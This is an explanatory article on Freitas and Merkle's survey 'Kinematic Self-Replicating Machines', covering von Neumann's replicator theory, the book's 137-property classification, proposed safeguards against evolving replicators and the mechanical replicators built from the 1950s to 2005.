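# Freitas and Merkle's "Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines" and the design space of replicators

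## What is a kinematic self-replicating machine, and what does the book survey?

A kinematic self-replicating machine builds a copy of itself by moving and joining pieces of matter. The word "kinematic" distinguishes it from computer viruses and other patterns that copy themselves inside a computer. Both are replicators, the general name for anything that produces copies of itself from a supply of inputs. The mathematician John von Neumann began the theory in the late 1940s, and inventors had simple mechanical replicators working before the end of the 1950s. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) was the first general review of physical replicators in more than twenty years.

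### The book and its authors

Robert Freitas edited the previous review, Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which published the results of a NASA summer study on factories that could copy themselves on the Moon. He and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, signed the preface to the new book in April 2004. The Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, said in its announcement *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines book now free online* (2005) that the book describes every self-replicating system, proposed or built, that was public knowledge in 2004. In the preface, however, Freitas and Merkle call the survey incomplete. For example, a nondisclosure agreement kept them from describing a German design that was then awaiting a patent.

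The opening chapters introduce the idea of self-replicating machines and von Neumann's theory of them. Chapter 3 covers machines visible to the naked eye, and chapter 4 covers microscopic and molecular replicators, including natural ones. Chapter 5 discusses general engineering and safety questions and presents Freitas and Merkle's own classification, which lists 137 properties on which replicators can differ. Chapter 6, the last, argues for designing molecular replicators now, before anyone can build them.

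Freitas and Merkle had a stake in the answer. Both had worked at Zyvex, a Texas nanotechnology company that also helped fund the book. Semiconductor Digest's *Cryonics conference brings out nanotech's extreme optimists* (2002) reports them speaking as Zyvex scientists about robots that doctors would inject into patients by the billion. Between 2000 and 2003 they designed a molecular assembler, a proposed nanoscale machine that would build products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. They present it in chapter 4 as free of every known defect of earlier designs, but warn at the start of the chapter that its hypothetical designs go far beyond what experiments have shown.

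Reviewers liked the book. Moshe Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, counted 3,278 references, called it the "Definitive Reference" and found only two faults, the small type and a reference list that was not in alphabetical order. Sipper, a computer scientist who had written on self-replication, was not a detached judge, because the book relies on a distinction he had drawn and its back cover already carried his praise ("a bona fide MUST MUST MUST"). His review goes through the chapters on molecular assemblers without asking whether the designs would work. The back cover carries about fifteen endorsements, including one from Mark Bedau, editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, who called the book the standard reference in its field. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's 2020 history of self-replicators, is a better source. It ranks the book among the most comprehensive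 reviews of the field, especially for hardware, and recommends a 2020 review by Matthew Moses and Gregory Chirikjian for work after 2004.

### Von Neumann's two machines

People who doubted that a machine could copy itself had a reasonable argument. To build a copy, the machine needs a description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

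Von Neumann's way out, as Freitas and Merkle set it out, was to divide the machine into four parts. A constructor, A, builds whatever a set of blueprints describes. A copier, B, duplicates blueprints. A controller, C, switches the constructor and the copier on in turn. The blueprints themselves, written f(A + B + C), describe the constructor, the copier and the controller, and nothing else. The whole machine is therefore

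(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

The controller starts the copier, which makes a second set of blueprints. It then starts the constructor, which follows the original set to build a new A, B and C and attaches them to the duplicate set. There are now two complete machines. The constructor follows the blueprints as instructions, while the copier duplicates them mark by mark without interpreting them, as a photocopier would. The blueprints therefore don't need to include a description of themselves, which avoids the regress. Molecular biologists later found the same double use in living cells, where ribosomes and their supporting machinery carry out the genetic instructions and polymerase enzymes copy the DNA that holds them.

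If the blueprints also describe another device, D, the same procedure builds a new A, B and C with a D attached, and joins all four to a copy of the enlarged blueprints. The replicator then works as a factory, making a product along with its offspring. It can also evolve, because every later generation inherits any change to the blueprints.

Von Neumann tried twice to turn this logic into a concrete design. His kinematic model, presented in lectures in 1948 and 1949, puts the machine in a "sea" of floating spare parts. Freitas and Merkle count as few as eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the other four are mechanical: a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds and a device that cuts. The machine catches a part and tests it to identify it. A signal element passes on a pulse, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. If the part is the one the instructions specify,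 the machine joins it to the growing copy; otherwise it throws the part back and tries another. The instructions are stored on a tape made of girders, where a protruding girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0. When the body is finished, the parent copies its tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on.

Von Neumann left energy out of this model but intended to address it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. No one ever built the machine or completed its design, and one estimate put the number of parts it would need in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

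Von Neumann also seems to have been dissatisfied that the kinematic model did not lend itself to proof. His friend Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the sea of parts with an infinite grid. In the resulting cellular model, every square holds the same simple automaton, which has 29 possible states. Its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbors. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the parent is a large pattern of active squares that extends an arm into an inactive region and converts the squares there, one at a time, into the types listed in its memory. Once this has produced an inactive offspring, the parent copies its instructions into the offspring's empty memory, activates the offspring, and withdraws the arm. Von Neumann died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it and published it in 1966.

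The cellular model showed that a machine can copy itself without paradox, but it left out most of the engineering. Every part is already in place on the grid and needs only a signal to change its type, so the machine never has to find, carry or align anything. Later research went mostly to cellular models, where an experiment needs only a computer. Freitas and Merkle's book covers kinematic machines, which are built from physical parts.

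### Copies with and without variation

Von Neumann did not think copying alone was much of an achievement, since growing crystals do it. He proposed that "self-reproduction" should also require the ability to pass on mutations. He knew that simpler arrangements were enough for copying, and according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, his architecture of constructor, copier and blueprints was an answer to the harder question of how complex a machine must be before its descendants can evolve.

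Freitas and Merkle adopt the distinction between replication and reproduction but reverse the preference. They use "replication" for making an exact physical or functional duplicate, which can be a fully planned process with nothing random in it, and "reproduction" for making copies with heritable variation, on which natural selection can act. They want machines that replicate but do not reproduce, chiefly for safety. They argue that artificial replicators can be made "inherently safe", while most artificial reproducers probably cannot.

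Freitas and Merkle report in a footnote that the biochemist Gerald Joyce disagreed. He thought most of his colleagues would reject this vocabulary and speak instead of error-free and error-prone self-replication. His wording has the advantage of showing that the two categories differ in degree, since every physical copying process makes some errors. A machine stays in the safe category only as long as its errors are too rare to matter or leave the offspring unable to copy itself. Whether a machine meets this condition depends on its design and can't be settled by definition.

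The prefix "self" can refer to what the machine makes (a copy of itself) or to how it works (without help). Hardly anything replicates without some help, so Freitas and Merkle use "replication" and "self-replication" interchangeably and deal with the question of help in their classification.

### The Fallacy of the Substrate

Engineers call the inputs from which a replicator builds its copy its substrate. Freitas and Merkle describe substrates ranging from a hot plasma of all 92 natural elements, through blocks of pure metal, rolled bars and wires, and cut gears, to finished motors and computer chips. In their view, a device that turns any one of these into a copy of itself is a replicator. They call the belief that one can define replication without mentioning the inputs the "Fallacy of the Substrate". They count as one form of it the common objection that only copying from raw, disordered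 matter is real copying.

Their main illustration comes from the NASA study, in which Freitas and Gilbreath imagined a working industrial robot in a row of others that were complete except for one fuse. The working robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbor, which becomes an exact working duplicate. In the 2004 version, the unfinished robots arrive on a belt of their own, "99.99%-complete", and the authors conclude that the robot has undeniably replicated.

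A second example is biological. By Freitas and Merkle's account, the American microbiologist Sol Spiegelman tried in the mid-1960s to find the smallest molecule that could replicate. He started with the genetic material of a virus that infects bacteria, a single strand of RNA 4,500 nucleotides (chemical letters) long. He kept it in a test tube with a constant supply of loose nucleotides and of replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. In the wild, the virus has to carry instructions for making that enzyme and a protective coat. In the tube it didn't need those instructions, and strands that lost them copied more efficiently. Within seventy generations, strands of 220 nucleotides had replaced all the others. They shrank no further because the enzyme could not have recognized a shorter strand. The short strands multiplied very quickly in the tube but could not survive outside it.

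The short strand is an excellent replicator in Spiegelman's tube but debris in a pond, so nobody could tell from the strand alone whether it is a replicator. The example therefore serves Freitas and Merkle's purpose, but it also introduces evolution, which they would rather keep out. The strands varied, competed and passed on their deletions, which makes them reproducers in the book's own terms. The generous supply of inputs changed the direction of their evolution without stopping it.

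The argument is persuasive as a point about words, because a definition that required replicators to start from raw matter would exclude people as well as viruses. A virus borrows nearly all of its machinery from the cell it infects. People borrow less, but they still depend heavily on their surroundings. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that specifying a human-sized mass of randomly assorted atoms would take about 10^28 bits, whereas human chromosomes hold about 10^10, and they attributed the difference to the highly ordered environment in which people live.

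The test also admits trivial cases. A row of standing dominoes passes, since each falling domino produces another falling domino. Fire passes too, as does a letter in a room full of photocopiers. Freitas and Merkle mention all three, and they quote the theorist Herman, who complained in 1973 that the field needed new mathematical conditions to exclude trivial cases. In the earlier NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath called their own robot "almost the most trivial case of replication imaginable", because nearly all the complexity lay in the waiting robots and almost none in the act of inserting a fuse. They treated replication as a continuum and suggested measuring it by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the job. The fuse robot's program need only find a fuse, find the holder and push, while von Neumann's cellular machine would need perhaps a million bits.

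With a measure of that sort, the Fallacy of the Substrate becomes a useful rule that anyone reporting a replicator should say what it was fed. Without one, it can make an easy success look like a hard one. Freitas and Merkle make this mistake when they discuss the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who inferred from von Neumann's work that a replicator might need around 100,000 parts. They consider him refuted by mechanical devices from the late 1950s that had about a dozen. Those devices do refute a claim about all replicators, but they don't show how many parts a machine would need if, like von Neumann's, it had to build from simple components and follow a program. The two part counts aren't comparable because the machines start from different substrates.

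### Closure

The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had reached a similar position in 1967. According to *More Recent Developments*, he called everything a replicator needs around it the *Rahmen*, or frame, including raw materials, energy, prefabricated parts and tools. He judged a replicator's autonomy by how elaborate a frame it required. Freitas and Merkle's term for this autonomy is closure, the degree to which a system can supply everything it needs to copy itself.

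Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter (whether the system can make and handle all of its own parts), energy (whether it can generate enough power in the right forms) and information (whether it can control every step). A part that a replicator needs but cannot make is called a vitamin part, by analogy with vitamin C, which people have to get from food. Microchips are the usual example for large machines, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A machine with complete closure would still take in matter and energy from outside, but it would collect them itself. The fuse robot has close to zero matter closure, because it can make neither robots nor fuses.

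## How does the design space describe a replicator and its safeguards?

Replicators can differ in many ways besides closure and substrate. Freitas and Merkle set out to list all the ways, so that an engineer could describe any physical replicator, living or artificial, by giving a value for each property. Their map of the design space has 137 properties in 12 lettered groups. They also meant it as a list of safeguards to choose from, since many of the properties have a safer and a more dangerous setting.

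### Earlier taxonomies

The book reviews eight earlier classifications, most with narrower purposes. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins sorted replicators partly by whether they influence their own chances of replicating. Others listed the critical subsystems of living things, classified methods of assembling microscopic parts, or sorted self-replicating robots.

The biologist Eörs Szathmáry's scheme, which Freitas and Merkle date to 1995–2000, comes closest to theirs in form. It has five properties with two values each, so it allows at most 32 classes. One property is whether replicators have a limited or unlimited range of heritable variants. Another is whether they can copy themselves alone or only as a group. Both are also on the map, as L3 and F1.

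Later authors have preferred a coarser classification into three kinds, which is easy to remember but leaves out nearly every choice a designer has to make. *Artificial life* (2021) distinguishes standard replicators, which copy themselves, from evolvable ones, which can also evolve by natural selection, and manufacturing ones, which also make other goods. *More Recent Developments* uses the same three kinds and notes that the 2004 survey covers them all but concentrates on the manufacturing kind.

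### The twelve groups

| Group | Number of properties | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| A. Replication control | 9 | Who or what directs the replicator, and who can stop it |
| B. Replication information | 12 | The size, storage and security of the instructions |
| C. Replication substrate | 12 | The surroundings and inputs, including their temperature and disorder |
| D. Replicator structure | 13 | Size, mass, boundary and onboard computer |
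| E. Passive parts | 11 | Components with no power or control of their own |
| F. Active subunits | 10 | Components with power or control, such as an arm or a whole robot |
| G. Replicator energetics | 8 | Sources, storage and efficient use of energy |
| H. Replicator kinematics | 7 | How the replicator moves and handles parts |
| I. Replication process | 26 | Methods, timing, error rates and security of construction |
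| J. Replicator performance | 8 | Replication time, lifespan, number of offspring, closure and waste |
| K. Product structure | 9 | The size, makeup and accuracy of the products |
| L. Evolvability | 12 | Whether copies vary and pass on their variations |

Property A1, control autonomy, records where a replicator's instructions come from. A bacterium carries its instructions in its DNA, while replicators in a broadcast architecture carry no blueprint and follow instructions sent from outside. Freitas and Merkle compare this to how ribosomes build proteins inside cells, using messenger molecules sent out by the nucleus. Blocking those messengers stops protein production and therefore replication. In one experiment they cite, such a block cut production of a single protein by 98%. A machine's control autonomy can also change. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's proposed lunar factory could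 have started under remote control and become more autonomous as it matured. A broadcast replicator is therefore safe only as long as nobody upgrades it to control itself.

A8, the external veto, is an outsider's ability to shut the replicator down. The book models it on the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. A robot must cut power to its drive and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. This is better than an off switch because the robot stops by default, without having to receive a command.

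A9, the embedded veto, is a switch inside the replicator that prevents copying under set conditions. For example, researchers gave a tobacco plant a gene that keeps its seeds from germinating, then crossed it with a plant carrying another gene that represses the first. The offspring have both genes and can pollinate themselves indefinitely. If they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate, and the resulting seeds cannot grow.

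D13, contiguity, records whether the replicator is one body or a set of scattered parts. Freitas and Merkle quote the systems engineer George Friedman, who found it more practical to think of a large set of cooperating units, such as a factory, than of the single machine people tend to imagine. All the factories in the United States together already make more factories, and on the map they count as one scattered replicator that needs a great deal of human help.

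B10, triviality, is meant to deal with cases like the fuse robot. Freitas and Merkle suggest dividing the number of bits needed to describe the whole replicator by the average number needed to describe one of its parts. The fuse robot scores very low, while a machine that builds itself from single atoms scores extremely high. They add that at least 30 mathematical descriptions of complexity exist, and leave later theorists to derive a usable measure from them. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) addresses another property, C10, the disorder of the inputs. It uses entropy to describe how well a replicator copes with disorder, and explains how restricting the motion of parts makes assembly easier.

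J7 is closure, the share of what goes into its copies that a system can make itself. If that share is C, each ton of outside parts yields 1/(1 − C) tons of machinery, according to a formula that Freitas and Merkle take from Friedman. A ton of parts yields 10 tons at 90% closure and 100 tons at 99%, so a factory that still imports its microchips can be very productive.

Offspring fertility (L2) is whether a replicator's copies can make copies themselves. A machine that makes one sterile copy a day has 30 offspring after 30 days. If every copy also makes one a day, there are more than a billion machines after the same 30 days. Capping the number of generations (J5) is not a complete safeguard by itself, because a single generation may be very large.

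For L4, replication fidelity, Freitas and Merkle draw on the theorist Luksha. He treats each machine as a point in a space of characteristics. With two characteristics, x and y, the difference between machines a and b is the ordinary distance

d(a,b) = √((x_a − x_b)² + (y_a − y_b)²).

Besides exact copying, Luksha distinguishes "near replication of an ancestor", where every generation stays within some distance D of the original machine, from "near replication of a parent", where each generation stays within D of the one before. In the second case, small errors can add up, and after t generations a machine may differ from the original by as much as tD. Comparing each machine only with its parent would not reveal this drift.

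### A bacterium and a molecular assembler

The gut bacterium *E. coli* and the molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed are useful to compare. The assembler is broadcast-controlled and has not been built, so its figures are estimates.

| Property | *E. coli* | Assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Control (A1) | Onboard, in its DNA | Broadcast from outside |
| External veto (A8) | None built in | Stop the broadcast |
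| Description size (B6) | 9.3 million bits | About 50 million bits |
| Contiguity (D13) | One cell | One device, with its blueprint elsewhere |
| Mass (D6) | 2.5 × 10^-16 kg | 3.9 × 10^-15 kg |
| Diet (E5) | Very many substances | Acetylene and one kind of vitamin molecule |
| Energy per copy (G7) | 1.2 × 10^-8 J | 1.5 to 5.9 × 10^-5 J |
| Fertile offspring (L2) | Yes | Yes, while the broadcast and supplies last |
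| Fidelity (L4) | Mutations pass to offspring | No onboard blueprint to mutate |
| Gene exchange (L12) | Swaps DNA with other bacteria | No genes to exchange |

The assembler would be about 16 times heavier than the bacterium *E. coli* and would use roughly 80 to 300 times as much energy per kilogram copied. Its description is also about five times longer. Its safety comes from its dependence on people for instructions and food, not from simplicity. *E. coli* doesn't depend on people for either, and Freitas and Merkle note that it has at least 285 transport systems for taking in different substances.

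The row for D13 also shows that the map is ambiguous, because a machine's position depends on which parts are counted as belonging to it. If the transmitter and the computer behind it count as parts of the replicator, the assembler becomes a scattered machine that carries its own blueprint, and its value on A1 changes too.

### Are there 10^70 kinds of replicator?

Freitas and Merkle conclude that the map identifies more than 10^70 theoretically distinct subclasses of replicator. That number must come from multiplying the numbers of values that the properties can take. If each of the 137 properties had two values, there would be 2^137 subclasses, or about 10^41. Reaching 10^70 requires an average of about 3.2 values per property (10^(70/137)). In an abstract written before the book came out, they gave more than 100 properties and more than 10^50 subclasses, which implies nearly the same average.

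The number of subclasses therefore depends on how finely one describes a machine. Toth-Fejel (2004), in *Modeling Kinematic Cellular Automata*, a design study for NASA, says the map had only 116 properties when the study began. He proposed three more, which at 3.2 values each would multiply the number of subclasses by more than 30, even if no new machine were built. Some properties, such as mass, are continuous, so the classifier chooses how many values to divide them into.

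Multiplying is also valid only if the properties vary independently, and some don't. Freitas and Merkle call C1 and D1 interdependent, because a replicator that moves physical parts cannot operate in a purely virtual environment. Genomic redundancy (L5) does not apply to a broadcast replicator, which carries no genome. Each property determined by the others reduces the total by a factor of about 3.2, so twenty such properties would reduce it to roughly 10^60.

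The corrected number is still enormous, and the book's conclusion that engineers have explored very little of the space still holds. But the book gives the count without estimating how many combinations could work. For comparison, it cites the computer scientist John Koza's figure of more than 10^292,480 possible cellular automata with 200,000 cells and 29 states. Koza's total includes every arrangement of states, even those that copy nothing, just as the figure of 10^70 includes every combination of values, even those nobody could build.

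A better test of the map is whether it helps anyone design a machine. Toth-Fejel used it while designing a replicator made of small robotic modules, and reported that just placing the design on the map helped him see its weaknesses and find neighboring designs that might be better. He skipped some properties, and dealt with energy only by assuming a power supply plugged into a wall socket. His report is encouraging, but it covers only one user's experience, and Freitas was a consultant on the project.

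### Making mutants fail

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design makes it unable to survive mutation or evolve, and if it does not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. The condition about resources is aimed at "gray goo", a scenario in which microscopic replicators turn the natural environment into copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of it in 1986.

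The main safeguards in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* are broadcast control and the vitamin architecture, which makes the replicator depend on outside supplies of "vitamins", parts it can't make itself. Both safeguards keep something the replicator needs outside it, and both can work on living things. Freitas and Merkle describe therapeutic gut bacteria from which researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacteria survive in the gut, where thymidine is available, and die within 72 hours outside it. The vitamin safeguard works only where the vitamin is absent, so the best vitamin is a substance that doesn't occur in nature.

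Replicators that carry their own instructions need a different safeguard. Freitas and Merkle suggest a checksum, a short number that depends on every character of the blueprint. The machine recalculates the number before it builds anything. If the result is wrong, the machine stops, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Encryption can have a similar effect. With a suitable code, one wrong character turns the blueprint into gibberish when the machine decodes it, so a copying error produces a useless machine instead of the slightly different one that natural selection requires.

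Replicators of different kinds should also be unable to exchange genetic information (L12). In 1989, Merkle argued against giving artificial replicators any form of sex, because it is a major mechanism of evolution and even bacteria exchange DNA. Without exchange, a harmful change that arises in one line stays in that line.

Toth-Fejel thought it fairly easy to design machines that don't evolve, and he considered runaway replication extremely unlikely. His own machines would run on low-voltage direct current, which no ecosystem supplies, and would use error-correcting codes to protect an instruction set of about 500 kilobytes.

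### The Foresight Guidelines and the proposed ban

Many of these measures also appear in the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft in 1999 and 2000. The Guidelines rule out artificial replicators that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but only discourage evolution. They also call for encrypted blueprints, records of every replication, termination dates, and dependence on an artificial fuel, an artificial vitamin or a broadcast signal. They rely largely on self-regulation, with incentives such as cheaper insurance for companies that comply. The physicist Freeman Dyson found them "a bit too cautious" but thought that people could relax them later.

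The Guidelines had some influence in Washington. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, among other things. The final law limited the study to whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

Freitas and Merkle go further than the Guidelines. They want national and international law to prohibit any artificial replicator that is not inherently safe. To support their optimism, they point out that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years and use them to make bread, cheese and, since 1982, insulin. But yeast and insulin-making bacteria mutate and evolve, so they are not inherently safe by Freitas and Merkle's own definition, and a literal reading of the ban would cover the engineered bacteria. Freitas had avoided this problem in 2000, when he proposed a moratorium only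 on nonbiological machines that forage for themselves.

Freitas and Merkle oppose a ban on all molecular nanotechnology, arguing that it would fail and would hold back responsible groups who might otherwise develop defenses. Bill Joy, a prominent critic of the technology, replied that a defensive "nanoshield" looked too dangerous to deploy. Freitas and Merkle's objection also applies in part to the narrow ban they propose, since anyone willing to break a general ban could break a narrow one. They accept this and rely on monitoring and defenses to catch violators, as governments do with chemical and nuclear weapons.

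### Defects that bypass the blueprint

Nearly all the safeguards against mutation protect the instructions. The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out that this may not be enough, because offspring might inherit errors that aren't in the instructions. A robot arm with a small construction error might build arms with the same error, even if the blueprint is perfect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same possibility and compared it to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA.

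Broadcast control, checksums and encryption would all miss such a defect. The book comes closest to an answer with an argument drawn partly from Yudkowsky himself. Living things evolve easily because small changes produced them, whereas an engineered design tends to break when changed at random, so an error is unlikely to produce another working design. That is plausible for most errors, but Phoenix's example is an arm that still works, and a population of such arms would have the multiplication, heredity and variation that natural selection requires.

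The danger seems limited as long as the other safeguards hold. A machine with a crooked arm still has no blueprint and cannot make its own vitamin parts, so the faulty line could not survive outside the factory. The line could still lower product quality or gradually weaken another safeguard. Comparing finished machines with the original would catch many such faults, and a cap on generations would limit how far they could build up. But a designer would have to show by testing that a replicator cannot evolve. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had audited the designs against the mutations most likely to occur.

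He also thought deliberate misuse was a greater danger than mutation. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that "human abuse" is by far the most likely source of serious trouble with a replicator that has encrypted instructions, rare nutrients, broadcast power and a design that cannot evolve. A design that can resist a determined attacker will probably resist random errors too.

### Manufacturing without free-standing replicators

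Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that nanoscale manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Freitas and Merkle report that the pair proposed nanofactories, fixed installations full of tiny fabricators that need not move about, use natural resources or undergo gradual mutation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group, explained why such a factory could not turn into gray goo by accident. Gray goo would have to combine five abilities in one tiny device: moving around, protecting itself from the environment, carrying its own blueprints, digesting random chemicals, and building. The fabricators can only build, and they stop working once removed from the factory. Drexler saw little incentive to create dangerous replicators on purpose and considered nanotechnology-based weapons a more serious problem.

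Drexler compared safe systems to a blacksmith's tools, which the blacksmith can use to make another set but which do nothing by themselves. He called such systems "autoproductive" rather than self-replicating. Freitas and Merkle disliked the word, because "auto" means "self" and the tools need help. In their terms, the tools are replicators with no closure in control or handling. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and both sides would permit much the same machines. Freitas and Merkle also concede that the benefits of molecular manufacturing do not strictly require machines to copy themselves. If so, industry would lose very little from a ban on free-ranging replicators.

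The Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* argues against using self-replication as a test of danger. It describes two versions of a nanofactory. One makes tiny blocks by molecular construction and assembles them into products. The other only assembles ready-made blocks supplied in cassettes. The block assembler has perhaps a tenth of the functions, but it would be fairly easy to design one made entirely of blocks, which could then copy itself. Getting the full factory to copy itself might take a hundred times as much machinery. A law against self-replication as such would therefore ban the simpler machine and allow the more capable one. Freitas and Merkle's proposal would avoid this mistake by prohibiting only replicators that could evolve or live off the natural world.

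## Which machines have copied themselves from ready-made parts?

Nearly every machine that has copied itself has worked like the Foresight Institute's block assembler, by joining parts that people made beforehand. Even these machines are rare. Freitas and Merkle report that Sipper arranged a contest at a 1998 conference, with a $1,000 prize for the most original self-replicating machine demonstrated there, but nobody entered.

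### Blocks and toy trains

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, reported the first working mechanical replicator in 1957. Freitas and Merkle describe its two kinds of block, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber, which slide along a track but cannot pass each other. When the track is shaken, loose blocks join only if the track already holds a linked pair. Collisions with that pair make them link up in the same order, so an AB pair produces more AB pairs and a BA pair produces more BA pairs.

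The Penroses' rules required that the same units be able to form more than one design, and that only a copy of the design already present, which they called the seed, could assemble automatically. The blocks therefore pass on one bit of information, the order of the pair. The Penroses meant their rules to exclude ordinary chain reactions, such as fire, which the book's looser definition admits.

Lionel Penrose later designed a more elaborate machine that moves about on a flat surface. It consists of two columns hooked together, each a stack of five blocks fitted with levers, springs and ratchets. Shaking brings loose columns into contact with the pair. The first to join releases one of the two hooks holding the pair together and sets a blocking device so that only one more column can join. That last column releases the other hook, and the group of four splits in the middle into two identical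 pairs, either of which can start again. Edward Moore, who also studied replicators, built an exact copy of the simpler model and wrote in 1962 that it worked reasonably well.

In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a physicist at Brooklyn College, built a replicator from a model train set. According to Freitas and Merkle, he first imagined a machine that would fetch parts from a kind of junkyard, but it was hard to design a motor that could pick up a motor like itself and put it down in exactly the right place. Jacobson avoided the problem by using parts that drove themselves.

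In his device, two kinds of engine, heads and tails, circulate in random order around a loop of track with several sidings. No copying happens while the sidings are empty. A head and a tail parked together on a siding form the replicator. When a loose head comes past, the parked head detects it and signals the parked tail, which opens a switch that sends the loose head onto the next siding. The pair captures a loose tail in the same way, then turns itself off, and the new pair repeats the process.

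Jacobson's copies can make copies themselves, but each pair makes only one copy, so the number of pairs grows by one at a time instead of doubling. The process ends when the engines or sidings run out or something goes wrong. Much of the copying also depends on the track's spacers, end stops and motor cutoffs. Jacobson designed a second version that would copy its own plan onto a blank punched card, as von Neumann's machine copies its tape, but he apparently never built it.

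### The LEGO robot

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built a replicator that steers itself. Jackrit Suthakorn, a graduate student, made it from LEGO parts with Chirikjian and a high school student, Andrew Cushing, and they published it in 2003. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the robot has four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. A second set of parts lies at known places on a two-by-three-meter surface marked with painted lines.

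The robot follows a line to the right tread, grips it, and follows another line to the assembly spot. There it pushes the tread against the new controller, while magnets and shaped blocks guide the two together. It fetches the left tread and the gripper in the same way. Twenty seconds after it is complete, the new robot switches itself on, drives to the starting point and begins making a copy of itself.

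The replication time was 135 seconds. In more than 20 trials, the builders saw only slight gripping errors, which they blamed on badly placed parts, and every copy could make copies. Freitas and Merkle report that the group's earlier robot needed three assembly stations, a human operator to control it at each one, and 45 to 75 minutes per copy.

Suthakorn believed that the 2003 machine was the first fully functional autonomous self-replicating robot. The claim is reasonable if "autonomous" means that the robot navigates by itself, which Penrose's blocks do not. But no step in the procedure copies the program, so the new controller must already have contained it. Suthakorn and Chirikjian later wrote that a truly self-replicating robot would ideally assemble all its subsystems from the most fundamental components. They turned to devices that copy control circuits by inspecting the original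 instead of following a stored description.

### Haldane's 100,000 parts

Freitas and Merkle consider Haldane's estimate of about 100,000 parts refuted by the devices of the 1950s, but his estimate was for a machine that starts from much simpler parts than those devices did. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny estimated that the body of von Neumann's machine would need at least 32,000 parts, including vacuum tubes, motors and batteries, and that its instructions would take another 150,000 bits.

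Penrose's larger machine has ten blocks, but people supply them already stacked in columns with working hooks and levers, so the machine only has to join two columns. Jacobson's replicator also has two parts, each a motorized engine. Haldane's figure has not been tested on the kind of machine he had in mind.

### The Cornell cubes

Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams worked with Hod Lipson, in his laboratory at Cornell University, on a replicating robot made of identical cubes, which they described in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). The paper appeared in May 2005, a year after Freitas and Merkle's survey, which it cites. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the university's announcement, gives the design. Each cube is about four inches on a side and has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, so a stack of cubes can bend. Each also contains a motor, electromagnets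 for gripping and releasing other cubes, and a processor that holds the complete program for copying.

The experiment began with a stack of four cubes, and went as follows:

1. The stack bends over, sets its top cube on the table and lets go of it.
2. The remaining three cubes bend to the side and pick up a new cube from a feeding point.
3. They place the new cube on top of the first one, then go back for more.
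4. The parent cannot reach across a robot of its own height, so the unfinished copy helps by bending and finally by standing itself up.

The robot was made of four cubes, so people had to supply four more for the copy. They placed these by hand at two feeding points and otherwise left the robot alone. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that replication took two and a half minutes. It adds that the designers had trouble keeping the cubes from toppling, and that Lipson saw practical difficulties in using more cubes.

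In Freitas and Merkle's classification, the robot's control is onboard (A1), because every cube carries the program and nobody transmits instructions. Its substrate (group C) is about as orderly as possible, since the cubes are finished, identical and in fixed places. Its energy (group G) comes entirely from outside, through contacts in the table. The offspring should be fertile (L2), since it has the same cubes and program, but the university's announcement describes only one round of copying.

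Onboard control is the riskier setting for A1, but it adds little risk here because every cube is a vitamin part and the robot stops when people stop supplying cubes or turn off the table. Chirikjian's *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* also recommends such dependence for practical systems, partly because it prevents runaway copying.

### Random parts and evolved designs

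The LEGO robot and the cubes both need parts in known places. Saul Griffith of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted machines that could copy themselves from parts arriving at random, as DNA does in a cell. Freitas and Merkle cover his first mechanical version, a string of pink and blue T-shaped tiles. Each tile binds only to tiles of its own color, so a second string with the same color sequence forms alongside the first, one tile at a time. When the last tile is in place, the two strings separate. The logic needs only five states and works for strings of any length, although the demonstration copied a string of just two tiles.

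Griffith chose strings because a machine that copies by contact can reach every unit in a string, but not the inner units of a solid object. He thought this was probably why living things copy linear molecules, which can fold into solid shapes afterward.

Griffith and colleagues published an electronic version in 2005. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes small blocks drifting on a shaking air table. Each block has hooks, sensors and a program that specifies which neighbors to accept. When matching blocks meet by chance, they stick together, and other rules detect and remove wrong attachments. A correct string helps others like it form, so the number of copies grows exponentially while loose blocks remain.

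A string passes its sequence to its copies, so it could also pass on an uncorrected error. *More Recent Developments* says that some machines in this line could in theory transmit mutations, but that they copy too slowly, and in surroundings too specialized, to evolve significantly in practice.

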